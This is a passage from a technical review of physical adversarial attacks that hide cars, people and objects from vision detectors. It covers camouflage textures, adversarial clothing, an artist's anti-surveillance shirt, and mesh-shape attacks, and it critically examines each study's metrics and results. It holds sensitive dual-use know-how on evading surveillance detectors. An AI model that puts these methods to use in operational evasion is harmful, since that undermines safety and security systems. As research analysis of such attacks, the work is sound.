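Matching the background lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 points. This is one of the clearest measurements of how much concealment reduces an attack's effectiveness, although the tests used only ten background pictures for each scene.

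It is less certain how well the penalty hides the car from people, because the FPA team did not ask any. The team considered such tests subjective. Instead, it compared the car with its background by colour and by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images. The penalty improved both measures in all three scenes. However, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that SSIM predicts human ratings poorly. Its rank correlation with their participants' ratings was 0.46 for simulated images and 0.36 for photographs, where 1 would mean the same order. They compared images of attacked and clean cars, not cars with their backgrounds, so their result is a reason for caution about FPA but does not test it directly.

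The effects of FPA's other penalties are harder to interpret. In CARLA, YOLOv5's AP50 was 0.979 for the plain car and 0.226 for a texture optimised without any of the penalties. Each penalty weakened the attack when added alone, with smoothness raising AP50 to 0.534 and printability raising it to 0.281. Adding both strengthened the attack, lowering AP50 to 0.088. Differences between optimisation runs may explain part of this.

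Li, Tan and colleagues also printed a texture for a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5, and the texture lowered YOLOv5's AP50 from 0.995 to 0.442. Its simulation results are identical to those for the version with only the smoothness and printability penalties, so the physical test seems to have used a texture made without the concealment penalty.

### Searching among the images a generator can produce

CNCA restricts the search differently, by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt, until an image appears. The attacker might type "yellow black graffiti" and use the resulting image as the car's texture.

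The model converts the prompt into a list of numbers. CNCA adds a second list, the adversarial feature, and sends both to the generator. CNCA then renders the car, runs the detector and uses the gradient to adjust only the adversarial feature. After each update, it limits every number in this feature to the range from −*τ* to *τ*. A smaller *τ* keeps the image closer to what the prompt alone would produce but gives the attack less freedom.

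FPA also uses a diffusion model, but it changes the model's weights during optimisation, which does not restrict the output to ordinary pictures. CNCA leaves its generator unchanged. It also rearranges the UV map to keep neighbouring panels together where possible, because cutting a natural image into scattered pieces would spoil it.

The table combines CNCA's user study with its tests in CARLA. The AP50 figures are averages over six detectors:

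| Texture | Naturalness (1 to 5) | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 4.68 | 0.779 |
| DAS | 2.05 | 0.723 |
| FCA | 2.11 | 0.650 |
| DTA | 1.86 | 0.541 |
| ACTIVE | 1.84 | 0.504 |
| CNCA | 2.84 | 0.495 |

CNCA was rated a full point more natural than ACTIVE and was about equally effective. But its rating was much closer to those of the other attacks than to the plain car's. The rating can't be compared directly with those of UPC and MeshAdv, because plain cars received different average ratings in the two studies.

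The table also leaves out *RAUCA*, an earlier method from the same group that optimises its texture without trying to make it look natural. *RAUCA* clearly beat ACTIVE against YOLOv3 in its own simulated tests, whereas CNCA did slightly worse than ACTIVE against that detector (an AP50 of 0.485 compared with 0.473). Making the texture look natural may therefore weaken the attack considerably, although only a test of both methods on the same images could measure by how much.

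Lyu and colleagues measured the price within CNCA by changing *τ* while keeping the prompt the same. Participants ranked the resulting textures by how natural they looked and how well they fitted the prompt:

| *τ* | Ranking score | YOLOv3's AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.79 | 0.606 |
| 0.5 | 3.54 | 0.449 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.479 |
| 1.5 | 1.46 | 0.481 |
| No limit | 1.71 | 0.520 |

The scores add up to almost 15, the total for ranks from 1 to 5, so they are probably average ranks with 5 as the best. If so, a score of 4.79 means most people ranked this texture the most natural of the five, not that it looked almost as natural as a plain car. The texture also did little to hide the car, since random colours alone lowered AP50 to 0.642 in CNCA's main test.

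Raising the limit *τ* from 0.1 to 0.5 made the attack much stronger but the textures less natural. Raising it further made the textures even less natural without strengthening the attack, and the texture made with no limit was less effective than three of those made with one. A moderate limit therefore does not seem to weaken the attack, perhaps because it makes the search easier.

YOLOv3's AP50 also varied with the prompt, from 0.479 for yellow and black graffiti to 0.561 for zebra stripes. On a printed 1:12 model car, CNCA lowered AP50 from 0.705 to 0.363 for YOLOv3, but only from 0.917 to 0.692 for RetinaNet. Participants rated only simulated cars, so the study doesn't show how natural the printed version looked.

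### Editing photographs of vehicles

Fang, Gong and colleagues take a photograph of a vehicle and generate a new version with different colours and patterns on the vehicle, rather than optimising a texture. They use "stealthiness" to mean that the vehicle fits its scene and has no unnatural patterns.

The user can match the vehicle to its immediate surroundings or to something common in that kind of scene. For example, the method makes a boat on a lake look like water. A vehicle matched to its immediate surroundings would need repainting whenever it moved, whereas a pattern based on the type of scene can stay the same. However, a scene-based pattern can look odd, because the method makes cars in car parks look like trees.

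The team trains in two stages. The first stage uses no detector and trains ControlNet, an additional network that guides a diffusion model with inputs such as an object's outline, to restyle vehicles. One loss keeps the pattern of light and dark on the vehicle close to the original, so that doors and windows stay recognisable. Another compares features that a neural network extracts from the vehicle and the reference area. In the second stage, the team adds a loss that falls when the detector treats the vehicle as background, and another that keeps the colours close to those of the first stage.

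Starting with the detector loss causes problems because the untrained system often fails to draw a vehicle in the right place. The detector then gives that area a low score, which the optimisation counts as a successful attack.

For the user study, participants saw three edited versions of a photograph and chose the one that best matched the reference area. The other two versions came from AdvCam and Diff-PGD. The table shows their choices beside Faster R-CNN's AP50 on COCO photographs:

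| Method | AP50, immediate surroundings | Chosen | AP50, typical object | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited vehicle | 85.6% | – | 85.6% | – |
| AdvCam | 64.7% | 10.4% | 66.4% | 3.0% |
| Diff-PGD | 61.1% | 36.5% | 64.6% | 11.7% |
| Fang and colleagues | 15.0% | 53.1% | 16.6% | 85.3% |

The new method did best on both measures, but the comparison favours it because AdvCam and Diff-PGD were made for classifiers and accept only a square piece of the reference area. Participants also had to choose one of the edited vehicles, so even the winner could have looked suspicious. The choices covered both aerial photographs and COCO images. On the aerial photographs, Diff-PGD did about as well as the new method when the reference was the immediate surroundings.

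In another study, Fang and colleagues asked which vehicle looked most natural in its scene. Participants chose the full method over versions of it with components removed in 94.6% of cases on COCO and 71.4% on the aerial photographs. These results suggest that the components make the vehicle look more natural, but again they don't show how it compares with an ordinary vehicle.

Blending in accounts for only a small part of the effect on the detector. Matching the immediate surroundings without the detector loss lowered AP50 on COCO from 85.6% to 67.2%, while the full method lowered it to 15.0%.

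The result is still a picture of a painted vehicle, not a texture for a real one. The method doesn't model the vehicle's 3D geometry, its material or changes in viewpoint. It uses the brightness of the original photograph as a rough substitute for shading, but it can't distinguish a shadow on a door from a dark reflection or dark paint. It also edits each photograph independently, so two pictures of the same car from different sides can get patterns that don't match. It doesn't determine the colour of the parts that the camera can't see.

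A small physical test avoided these problems by projecting the edited pictures onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. The camera stood close to the projector, so the test didn't include changes in viewpoint. Fang and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on 15 images, but with confidence thresholds of 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others. They give upper limits of 0.55 and 0.71 for the camouflaged vehicles' scores, so some could still count as detected at the threshold of 0.5 used for FPA and UPC.

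## Clothing, where the surface bends and moves

On a rigid car body, the camera position alone determines which texture points appear at which pixels, but on a clothed person the pose and the way the cloth falls also matter. An arm can cover half the chest, a fold can hide a strip of the pattern, and a camera at the side captures only a narrow part of the pattern. Garments are also sewn from flat pieces, so two points that touch on the body can be far apart on the printed cloth.

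Expectation over transformation can prepare a pattern for these changes only if the simulation includes them. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) bent their pattern during optimisation with a thin plate spline, which moves a few control points and stretches the rest of the image smoothly between them. They report a 57% success rate against YOLOv2 for the printed T-shirt, compared with 18% for a T-shirt printed with an earlier patch.

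### Logos on body models

*Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* used 3D models of three people. The team marked out a letter-shaped area on each body and mapped the same flat logo onto all of them, so every update to the logo changed all three. They never printed the logos and tested them only on rendered figures pasted onto photographs of places such as streets and parks.

An attack succeeded if the detector missed the figure, with confidence thresholds of 0.6 for YOLOv2 and 0.7 for YOLOv3. Within 10 degrees of the central view, an H-shaped logo succeeded in 88% of images against YOLOv2 and 74% against YOLOv3, while a G-shaped logo succeeded in 67% and 41%. Both detectors missed only 1% of figures without a logo. A logo optimised on two of the bodies succeeded in 40% of images of the third, so success depended a good deal on which bodies the logo was optimised for.

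The paper also reports success rates of 42% against SSD and 46% against Faster R-CNN, neither of which the team used in optimisation. It doesn't give the rate at which these two detectors missed the figures without a logo, so the logo may not account for all of those misses.

### A pattern that works wherever the camera cuts it

*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents AdvTexture, a method that covers cloth with a repeating pattern optimised so that any piece of it can fool the detector. The method uses no 3D models.

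Repeating an ordinary patch doesn't achieve this. In photographs of pedestrians, the patch by Thys and colleagues lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 1.000 to 0.352 when the whole patch was visible. When the team tiled the same patch and cut out pieces at random, average precision fell only to 0.827, because most pieces contained parts of several patches but no complete one.

AdvTexture has two stages. The first trains a generator that turns a grid of random numbers into a pattern. Each of its layers applies the same calculation at every position, so a larger grid produces a larger cloth with the same kind of pattern throughout. The second stage leaves the generator unchanged and searches for the best small grid to repeat.

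During this search, the program cuts pieces from the grid as if its opposite edges were joined. In a simpler version that works directly on pixels, the repeating unit is 300 pixels wide and each piece is 150. A piece that starts at column 250 takes the last 50 columns of the unit and the first 100. The optimisation therefore includes the joins between repeats, which will also appear in camera images.

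Randomly cut pieces of the finished texture lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 0.362, almost as far as the whole patch did. The generator without the second stage left it at 0.470, and the pixel version without the generator left it at 0.664.

For the physical test, three people wore each garment and turned slowly in a full circle 2 m from the camera, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. An attack succeeded if no box above the confidence threshold overlapped the person by more than half. The team averaged the success rate over nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9. A frame in which the wearer's best box scores 0.45 counts as 0.56 of a success, because the detector finds the wearer at four thresholds and misses them at five. With an average of 0.74, the detector may miss the wearer in fewer than 74% of frames at a low threshold and in more than 74% at a high one.

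These are the averages for the T-shirts, including tests against detectors for which the team had not optimised them:

| T-shirt optimised against | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random colours) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.743 | 0.526 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.518 | 0.701 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.617 | 0.237 | 0.930 | 0.848 |
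| Mask R-CNN | 0.547 | 0.359 | 0.873 | 0.855 |

Bright colours alone had almost no effect, as the test with the random shirt showed. How well a shirt worked against other detectors depended heavily on which detector it was made for, and the shirt made for YOLOv2 never worked against Faster R-CNN.

The team halved the size of the frames before running YOLOv3, which has separate branches for large, medium and small boxes. They suspected that the texture mainly fooled the medium branch, and the wearers appeared too large for it at full size. The YOLOv3 figures therefore apply to people who fill about half as much of the picture's height as these wearers did.

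The T-shirt worked against YOLOv2 almost every time from the front and back but less well from the side, where the camera sees less of the cloth. The amount of visible cloth probably also explains why the average was 0.893 for a dress, 0.771 for a T-shirt and 0.287 for a skirt. The T-shirt's average also fell with distance, from 0.791 at 1.6 m to 0.257 at 7 m, and many surveillance cameras are further away than that.

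### Seams, and a stricter definition of success

A year later, another team with some of the same members questioned how AdvTexture had measured success. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that AdvTexture's rule counts a person as missed even when the detector finds them but draws a box that overlaps the true one by less than half.

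AdvTexture was tested against Faster R-CNN on rendered people seen from all sides, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The attack succeeded in 99.98% of images when a detection needed an overlap of 0.5 with the person to count, but in only 21.73% when 0.1 was enough. Faster R-CNN had therefore found some part of the person in most of the images.

Their own method, AdvCaT, again uses 3D models of the clothes and also handles the seams. Its texture map is shaped like the flat pieces that a tailor sews together, so it is suitable for printing. But the program can't simulate shifting cloth by stretching this map, because that would move colours from the back of the shirt onto a sleeve and the blank space between pieces onto the chest.

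AdvCaT therefore uses a second map with the pieces joined at the seams. For each pixel, the program finds its point on the printing map, moves to the matching point on the joined map, shifts that point slightly, and returns to the printing map to read the colour there. A shift near a seam then reaches the neighbouring piece of cloth, as it would on a real shirt. The program also bends the body model and the clothes. Like *R-PGA*, it more often samples the viewing angles at which the detector's confidence is still high.

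To make the clothes look ordinary, the method restricts the texture to a few colours arranged like military camouflage. Each colour has a set of control points, and the probability that a pixel takes colour *k* is

*p*ₖ = *w*ₖ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ₖ = Σ exp(−*d*/*α*), summed over the control points of colour *k*

Here *d* is the distance from the pixel to a control point, and *α* sets how sharp the boundaries are. With *α* = 1, a pixel at a distance of 1 from the only green point and 3 from the only brown one has an 88% chance of being green. The optimiser moves the points, which reshapes the blotches. It can also adjust part of the random draw that picks each pixel's colour. Letting it adjust more of the draw strengthened the attack but made the pattern look less like camouflage.

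In a survey, 93 people rated pictures of T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). AdvCaT averaged 4.89, compared with 5.05 and 6.08 for two ordinary patterns.

The team then made T-shirts and trousers for three men of similar height, who turned in front of a camera 3 m away. They again used 192 frames for each outfit. A frame counted as a success if no box overlapping the wearer by at least 0.1 scored 0.5 or higher. Faster R-CNN never missed a wearer in random camouflage. Simulating how the cloth bends and shifts raised the optimised clothes' success rate from 19.27% of frames to 85.94%.

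Even in the better outfit, the wearer was detected in 27 of the 192 frames, about one in seven. A system that reacts to a single detection would probably flag the wearer within one full turn.

The pattern also transferred unevenly between detectors. In rendered images, the version made for Faster R-CNN succeeded in 92.22% of cases against the closely related Mask R-CNN but only 28.21% against YOLOv3, according to the full table of results. The main text gives 23.26% for YOLOv3.

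### Poses the designer has not seen

Turning in a circle is an easy test because the wearer's arms and legs hardly move. Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) argue in *UV-Attack* that patterns optimised on a static body model fail when people move a lot. They use a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns from pictures how a scene looks from any direction. Their version is dynamic, so it can also show the person in different poses.

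*UV-Attack* averages the loss over these poses and over camera views. It links the rendered person to a UV map, which lets it edit the clothing texture directly without computing gradients through the NeRF. The paper reports a large improvement over the best earlier method on poses not used in the optimisation.

*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by another team, tested several clothing patterns on rendered people in varied poses and reported a lower success rate for *UV-Attack*, 43.28% against Faster R-CNN. An attack counted as a success if the detector produced no box with both a score of at least 0.5 and an overlap of at least 0.1.

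### Views from a drone

Yan and colleagues designed VFACamou for people seen from drones. It also renders a moving person through a UV map, but produces the texture with a diffusion model. During optimisation, the camera circles the person at elevations between 2 and 18 degrees, and the person appears at four sizes. These angles are fairly low for a drone, and the optimisation does not cover views from overhead. At 18 degrees, a drone 30 m away along the ground is only about 10 m above the wearer.

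The loss is the largest overlap between the true box and any box that is labelled "person" and scores above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a box with an overlap of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.8 whether it scores 0.9 or 0.55, but 0 if it scores 0.49. Taken literally, this formula gives the optimiser a gradient for moving a box off the person but none for lowering its score.

Two further terms keep the texture close to a set of military colours and control how much it varies from point to point. They raised a computed measure of colour similarity to the background from 64.22% to 75.32%, but the team did not ask people whether the clothes blended in.

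The table compares rendered tests by the two teams, with Faster R-CNN as the detector and a confidence threshold of 0.5. It shows the success rate in per cent for each overlap that counts as a detection:

| Pattern | Tested by | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | Hu and colleagues, 2023 | 1.44 | 21.73 | 87.05 | 99.98 |
| AdvTexture | Yan and colleagues | 8.12 | 12.08 | 37.22 | 62.20 |
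| AdvCaT | Hu and colleagues, 2023 | 95.18 | 99.21 | 99.40 | 99.52 |
| AdvCaT | Yan and colleagues | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.50 | 3.68 |
| UV-Attack | Yan and colleagues | 43.96 | 43.28 | 45.42 | 46.60 |
| VFACamou | Yan and colleagues | 93.10 | 93.02 | 93.34 | 93.18 |

VFACamou's rate hardly changes with the overlap, so its successes rarely depend on a badly placed box. AdvCaT's fall from 99% to under 4% is much harder to explain. Varied poses may be part of the reason, but the body models and each team's implementation could matter as much. AdvCaT's printed clothes worked in 86% of frames, so the low figure can't be a general measure of the method.

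VFACamou's lead also depends on which detector the textures are optimised against. When that detector was YOLOv8, *UV-Attack* did better on five of the eight detectors tested, although the paper describes VFACamou as consistently ahead.

For the physical test, a drone filmed one person wearing a printed long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, in varying poses and from varying angles and distances. The success rate was the share of frames in which the detector missed the person. The paper plots this rate for five detectors and calls the attack strong, but describes no flight with the same person in ordinary clothes. The success rate therefore includes any frames in which the detector would have missed the person anyway because of distance or angle.

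### A shirt on public display

The artist Simon Weckert brought this research to a wider public with a colourful button-down shirt. Weckert (2026) says in *Digital Camouflage* that he trained the pattern with the open-source AdvTexture system and tested it against YOLO, a family of open-source detectors. He made the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin, which use AI to look for suspicious behaviour.

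Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes a demonstration in front of a camera running such a detector. The box labelled "person" disappeared when he held the shirt in front of his body and came back when he took it away. This resembled holding up a flat patch more than wearing a garment. Weckert's own video shows the shirt being worn, with boxes around passers-by but not the wearer.

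Neither account gives the success rate, number of trials, confidence threshold or YOLO version. Weckert says the results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* overstates the evidence by saying that AI video systems cannot detect the shirt.

Nobody has publicly tested the shirt on the cameras at Kottbusser Tor. The police have not said which software they use, and Weckert told Koebler that he could not claim the shirt works there. Weckert plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO. If the police cameras use a different type of detector, even a shirt that reliably fools YOLO might have no effect, as happened when the AdvTexture shirt made for YOLOv2 was tested on Faster R-CNN.

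## Changing the shape to mislead a camera

Printed film and cloth change an object's colours but not its shape. Changing the shape can also mislead a camera, even if the whole object is one colour, because the brightness of each part depends on which way it faces. This method suits plain objects such as a grey chair, on which a bright pattern would stand out.

### How a moved vertex changes the picture

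Each face of a mesh has a normal, an imaginary arrow that points straight out of it. Moving one of the face's vertices inwards or outwards turns this arrow. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, calculate the effect on brightness with a simple lighting model:

*s* = *a* + Σ *l*ₖ · max( *d*ₖ · *n*, 0 ), summed over the lamps

Here *s* is the shading of the face and *a* is the ambient light, which reaches every face equally. Lamp *k* has strength *l*ₖ and lies in direction *d*ₖ. The product *d*ₖ · *n* is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the normal *n*. The renderer multiplies the paint colour by *s* to get the colour in the picture.

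Suppose the ambient light is 0.2, a single lamp has a strength of 0.8, and a face points 60 degrees away from the lamp. The shading is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If one vertex is 10 cm from the opposite edge, moving it 1 cm straight out of the surface turns the face by 5.7 degrees. The shading can rise to 0.67 or fall to 0.53, depending on which way the face turns. On a smaller face, with the vertex 1 cm from the opposite edge, moving it 1 mm has the same effect, so tiny displacements can change the shading a lot on a mesh with many small faces. A face that points straight at the lamp is much less sensitive. Turning it by 5.7 degrees lowers its shading only from 1 to 0.996.

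Moving vertices can also shift the object's outline, so some pixels switch between showing the object and showing the background. MeshAdv handles these sudden changes with the approximate gradient in Kato's renderer.

### What MeshAdv minimises

The loss in MeshAdv has two parts:

*L* = *L*(attack) + *λ* · *L*(smoothness)

The number *λ* sets how heavily smoothness counts. Xiao and colleagues search for a suitable value in five rounds of 1,000 steps each.

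Against a classifier, the attack loss falls as the probability of a chosen wrong label rises. Against the detector YOLOv3, MeshAdv uses the disappearance loss that Eykholt and colleagues had developed for stop signs:

*L*(attack) = max *H*(*z*, *b*, *y*), over all grid cells *z* and boxes *b*

*H* is the probability of the label *y* for box *b* in cell *z*, where *y* is the kind of object to hide. As in *DTA*, the loss takes the maximum because one remaining box is enough for a detection.

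Without a smoothness term, the optimiser could cover the object in spikes. MeshAdv prevents this with a Laplacian penalty, which compares each vertex's displacement with those of its neighbours:

*L*(smoothness) = Σ |Δ*v*ᵢ − Δ*v*ⱼ|², summed over every vertex *i* and each of its neighbours *j*

Δ*v*ᵢ is the distance and direction that vertex *i* has moved from its original position. Suppose one vertex moves 2 cm while its six neighbours stay still. The squared difference for each pair is 0.02² = 0.0004 square metres. The sum counts each of the six pairs twice, once from each end, so the penalty is 12 × 0.0004 = 0.0048 square metres. If the whole object moves 2 cm, the penalty is zero because all the displacements are the same.

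The penalty also favours broad bumps over spikes. On a regular grid of triangles, if the six neighbours each move 1 cm in the same direction as the central vertex, the penalty is still 0.0048 square metres, although seven vertices have moved instead of one.

The Laplacian penalty therefore limits how abruptly the shape changes, but not how far its points move. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, describes another common penalty, the Chamfer distance. It compares the original and altered shapes by measuring how far the points of each are from the nearest points of the other, so unlike the Laplacian penalty, it increases when the whole object moves.

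### Results from one view and from many

Xiao and colleagues tested MeshAdv mainly on classifiers. They used single-colour 3D models from seven classes, including aeroplanes, bicycles, bottles and sofas. For each class, they chose 72 combinations of camera position and lighting in which the classifiers DenseNet and Inception-v3 both recognised the original model. They then altered the shape to make the classifier label it as each of the other six classes in turn.

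The attack succeeded in 100% of cases against DenseNet and 99.8% against Inception-v3, but each altered shape only had to work from one camera position under one lighting condition. The attack moved vertices most at sharply curved parts near the camera, such as edges, where moving them changes the surface normals most.

In a harder test, the team optimised each shape for several views and then tried it from 20 others in the same range. The table gives the share of unseen views in which the classifier chose the target label. The ranges are horizontal angles around the object:

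| Views used in optimisation | 45° to 60° | 35° to 70° | 15° to 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Adding views helped in every range, but with 15 views, success still fell from 79% in the narrowest range to 48% in the widest. Even the widest range covers only a sixth of a full circle. A car in traffic can be seen from any side, so misleading a camera there is much harder.

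The altered shapes remained easy for people to recognise. In an online study, 49 participants saw each image for two seconds and then chose between the true class and the attacker's target. They chose the true class in 99.29% of 3,820 trials. Participants were not asked whether they noticed anything odd, so the study does not show that the shapes looked normal.

### A more realistic renderer

Xiao and colleagues also rendered the altered shapes in Mitsuba, using the same camera positions and lighting. Mitsuba models light more realistically than Kato's renderer. DenseNet gave a wrong label in 59.8% of cases and Inception-v3 in 60.9%, but the classifiers rarely gave the label that the attacker had chosen.

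The 60% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifiers mislabelled the original shapes in Mitsuba. The team chose views in which the classifiers recognised every original shape, but checked this only with Kato's renderer. The published table doesn't include results for the originals in Mitsuba, so changing the renderer may have caused some of the errors.

The team also tried a case in which the attacker has the object's 3D model and a picture from Mitsuba but doesn't know the camera position or lighting. The program estimates the camera position by matching the object's outline, then the lighting by matching its brightness. It varies both estimates slightly while optimising the shape, so that small errors in them matter less. In one example, a classifier gave the altered aeroplane the chosen label, "hammerhead", when it was rendered in Mitsuba.

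### Hiding something else in the scene

In most of the few scenes used to test YOLOv3, an added object kept the detector from finding another object. In a simulated room, the team put a 3D model of a rabbit on a table and changed the rabbit's shape until YOLOv3 no longer detected the table. In another version, YOLOv3 detected nothing. The team also added a rendered object to a photograph of a street, which made YOLOv3 miss a dog in one version and a bicycle in another. In a scene rendered with Mitsuba, a reshaped rabbit made YOLOv3 miss a chair.

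These scenes show that shading on one object can affect the boxes around others, as can happen with a printed patch. They don't show that a car could hide itself by changing its own bodywork, and there are too few scenes to estimate a success rate. Every test of MeshAdv used rendered objects, so none measured how manufacturing errors or a real camera would affect the attack.

### Attacks on surface normals and lighting

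Other researchers were also attacking the physical properties of a scene. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, changed surface normals, lighting and material, and compared the results with attacks on individual pixels. They used 233 rendered pictures that two classifiers had labelled correctly. These are the success rates in per cent:

| What the attack changes | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
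|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00 | 99.57 |
| Surface normals | 89.27 | 88.41 |
| Lighting | 29.61 | 14.16 |
| Material | 18.88 | 3.43 |
| Normals, lighting and material together | 94.42 | 94.85 |

Normals worked best of the three physical properties because changing one normal affects only a small part of the picture, whereas changing the lighting affects the whole object. Even so, successful attacks on normals changed the picture almost twice as much as those on pixels.

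The high success rate for normals probably overstates how often a real shape could succeed. The method stores a separate normal for each pixel and can change them independently, but on a real surface neighbouring normals have to be consistent with each other. Xiao and colleagues criticise the method for this reason and say it may produce implausible shapes. MeshAdv avoids the problem by moving the vertices and calculating the normals from them.

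Zeng and colleagues also moved, rotated, recoloured and relit objects, without reshaping them, in Blender, a more realistic renderer that provides no gradient. These attacks succeeded on 14 of 102 pictures against AlexNet and 6 against ResNet-34, while pixel attacks succeeded on 99 and 102. The search method may partly explain the low numbers, since it estimated each gradient by rendering the scene with slightly higher and slightly lower values.

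Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, calculated how moving each vertex would turn the surface normals and change the shading. Their gradient ignored changes in the outline, which made the calculation fast. They also ran attacks that changed the lighting, which they represented as a sum of smooth patterns of light from all directions.

Both attacks often transferred to classifiers that the team had not used in the optimisation. Altered shapes succeeded in 40.1% to 71.1% of cases, depending on the classifier, and altered lighting in 43.5% to 81.2%. But the shapes almost never worked from new viewpoints:

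| Views used in optimisation | Lighting, success on unseen views | Shape, success on unseen views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 3.6% |

MeshAdv achieved 28% with five views even in its widest range. The two tests used different renderers, objects and selections of views, so they don't show which method is better. But both suggest that a small change in shape tends to work only near the views used to design it. Liu and colleagues made a model of a jaguar that a classifier labelled a cat from one side and a dog from another.

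Their only test with real photographs varied the lighting and left shapes unaltered. They trained one classifier on ordinary pictures, a second with 100 extra rendered images under random lighting, and a third with 100 under adversarial lighting. They then photographed oranges under projected patterns of light. The first classifier recognised the oranges in 4.6% of the photographs, the second in 40.4% and the third in 65.8%. The experiment shows that training on rendered lighting can help a classifier handle real lighting, though random lighting alone gave more than half of the improvement.

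### Cars seen from above

There is still less research on shape than on texture. Of the works Hull and colleagues surveyed, 15 attack textures and seven attack geometry. Some of those seven target LiDAR or simulate rain and snow. Objects designed to fool both cameras and LiDAR, such as those in MSF-ADV, also have to meet other requirements.

Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, compared texture and shape attacks on the same task. Their aerial images have a resolution of 12.5 cm per pixel, so a 4.5 m car is only 36 pixels long. They optimised each texture or shape against RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 together, using each detector's usual training loss but with the correct answer set to "no vehicles".

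They began with a texture that could use any colours and cover the whole car, including the windows. They then added three restrictions to make it easier to produce and use:

- **Resolution:** the pattern consists of squares about 15 cm wide on the roof, which someone could make from stickers.
- **Area:** parts such as the windows keep their original appearance, so that the car remains drivable.
- **Colours:** the pattern has only a few colours. The optimiser either chooses them itself or has to use five common colours from the aerial backgrounds.

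The shape attack pushes vertices outwards from the centre of the car and keeps the two sides symmetrical. Each vertex can move by up to a set fraction of the car's width. At a fraction of 0.4, a vertex on a car 1.8 m wide can move up to 72 cm. If both sides moved that far, the car would be more than 3 m wide. These changes are far larger than the ones in MeshAdv, which people could barely see.

The team measured success with a stricter version of the usual rate. They subtracted the number of cars the attack newly reveals from the number it newly hides, then divided by the number detected originally. Suppose a detector finds 190 of 200 plain cars. After the attack, it misses 60 of those 190 but finds 5 of the other 10. The success rate is (60 − 5)/190, or 28.9%, instead of the usual 60/190, or 31.6%.

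The table gives this rate in per cent, averaged over the three detectors. PyTorch3D drew the pictures for the optimisation, while Blender provided a more realistic test:

| Change to the car | PyTorch3D | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted texture | 95.77 | 70.02 |
| Texture in squares | 94.75 | 63.83 |
| Texture with windows and other parts uncovered | 75.76 | 44.43 |
| Squares, uncovered parts, colours chosen by the optimiser | 68.39 | 42.15 |
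| Squares, uncovered parts, five background colours | 12.70 | 44.64 |
| Random squares in five background colours, whole car | 3.16 | 20.24 |
| Shape only, limit 0.4 | 89.82 | 78.86 |
| Shape, limit 0.2, with squares in five background colours | 89.34 | 77.86 |

Using squares weakened the attack by only 1 point in PyTorch3D and 6 in Blender. Fine detail would be hard to see anyway, since each square is little larger than a pixel in the aerial images. Leaving parts of the car uncovered weakened the attack much more, by 20 points in PyTorch3D and 26 in Blender.

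The effect of limiting the colours depends on the renderer. This is clearest for textures that already have squares and uncovered parts. With no limit on colours, these textures lowered average precision by 24.20 points in PyTorch3D and 37.47 in Blender. Letting the optimiser choose a few colours made almost no difference. With the five background colours, the drop was only 2.53 points in PyTorch3D but 38.32 in Blender, so a restriction that appeared to ruin the attack during optimisation did not weaken it in the more realistic test. Random textures also worked better in Blender, so part of the effect there came from the detectors' difficulty with unusual cars.

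Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that changing only the shape is less effective than using an unrestricted texture. Their success rates support this in PyTorch3D, but in Blender changing the shape had the higher success rate, at 78.86% compared with 70.02%. Changing the shape also reduced average precision more than the texture did in both renderers.

The study doesn't show how much of this result depends on optimisation, because it includes four random textures but no random shape. Pushing parts of a car outwards by up to 72 cm could make a detector miss it simply because it no longer has the proportions of a car. A test with equally large random bumps would show how much the optimised shape adds.

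The team halved the limit on displacement, from 0.4 to 0.2, with almost the same success by combining the shape change with a simple texture. The displacement could still reach 36 cm. The team chose these limits with a formula that weighs success against the size of the change, so a different weighting would have produced different limits.

The researchers also scored each design for production cost, installation and effect on driving. The texture with all three restrictions and five background colours scored +3, and the combination of shape and coloured squares scored −2. The shape attack and the unrestricted texture both scored −3, although printing film for a car is routine work, unlike rebuilding its bodywork. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they didn't build any of the designs.

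The team had also trained the detectors on rendered cars. The detectors' average precision was only 49% to 64% on real aerial photographs, compared with 79% to 98% on the plain cars in Blender. The same shapes might therefore have different success rates against a detector trained on real photographs.

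## Shapes that hide objects from LiDAR and from combined sensors

Changing an object's shape to alter its shading in a photograph also moves the points that a LiDAR sensor records. Many self-driving cars carry both cameras and LiDAR so that each can make up for the other's mistakes. A shape that misleads both at once would remove that protection.

### From a surface to a point cloud

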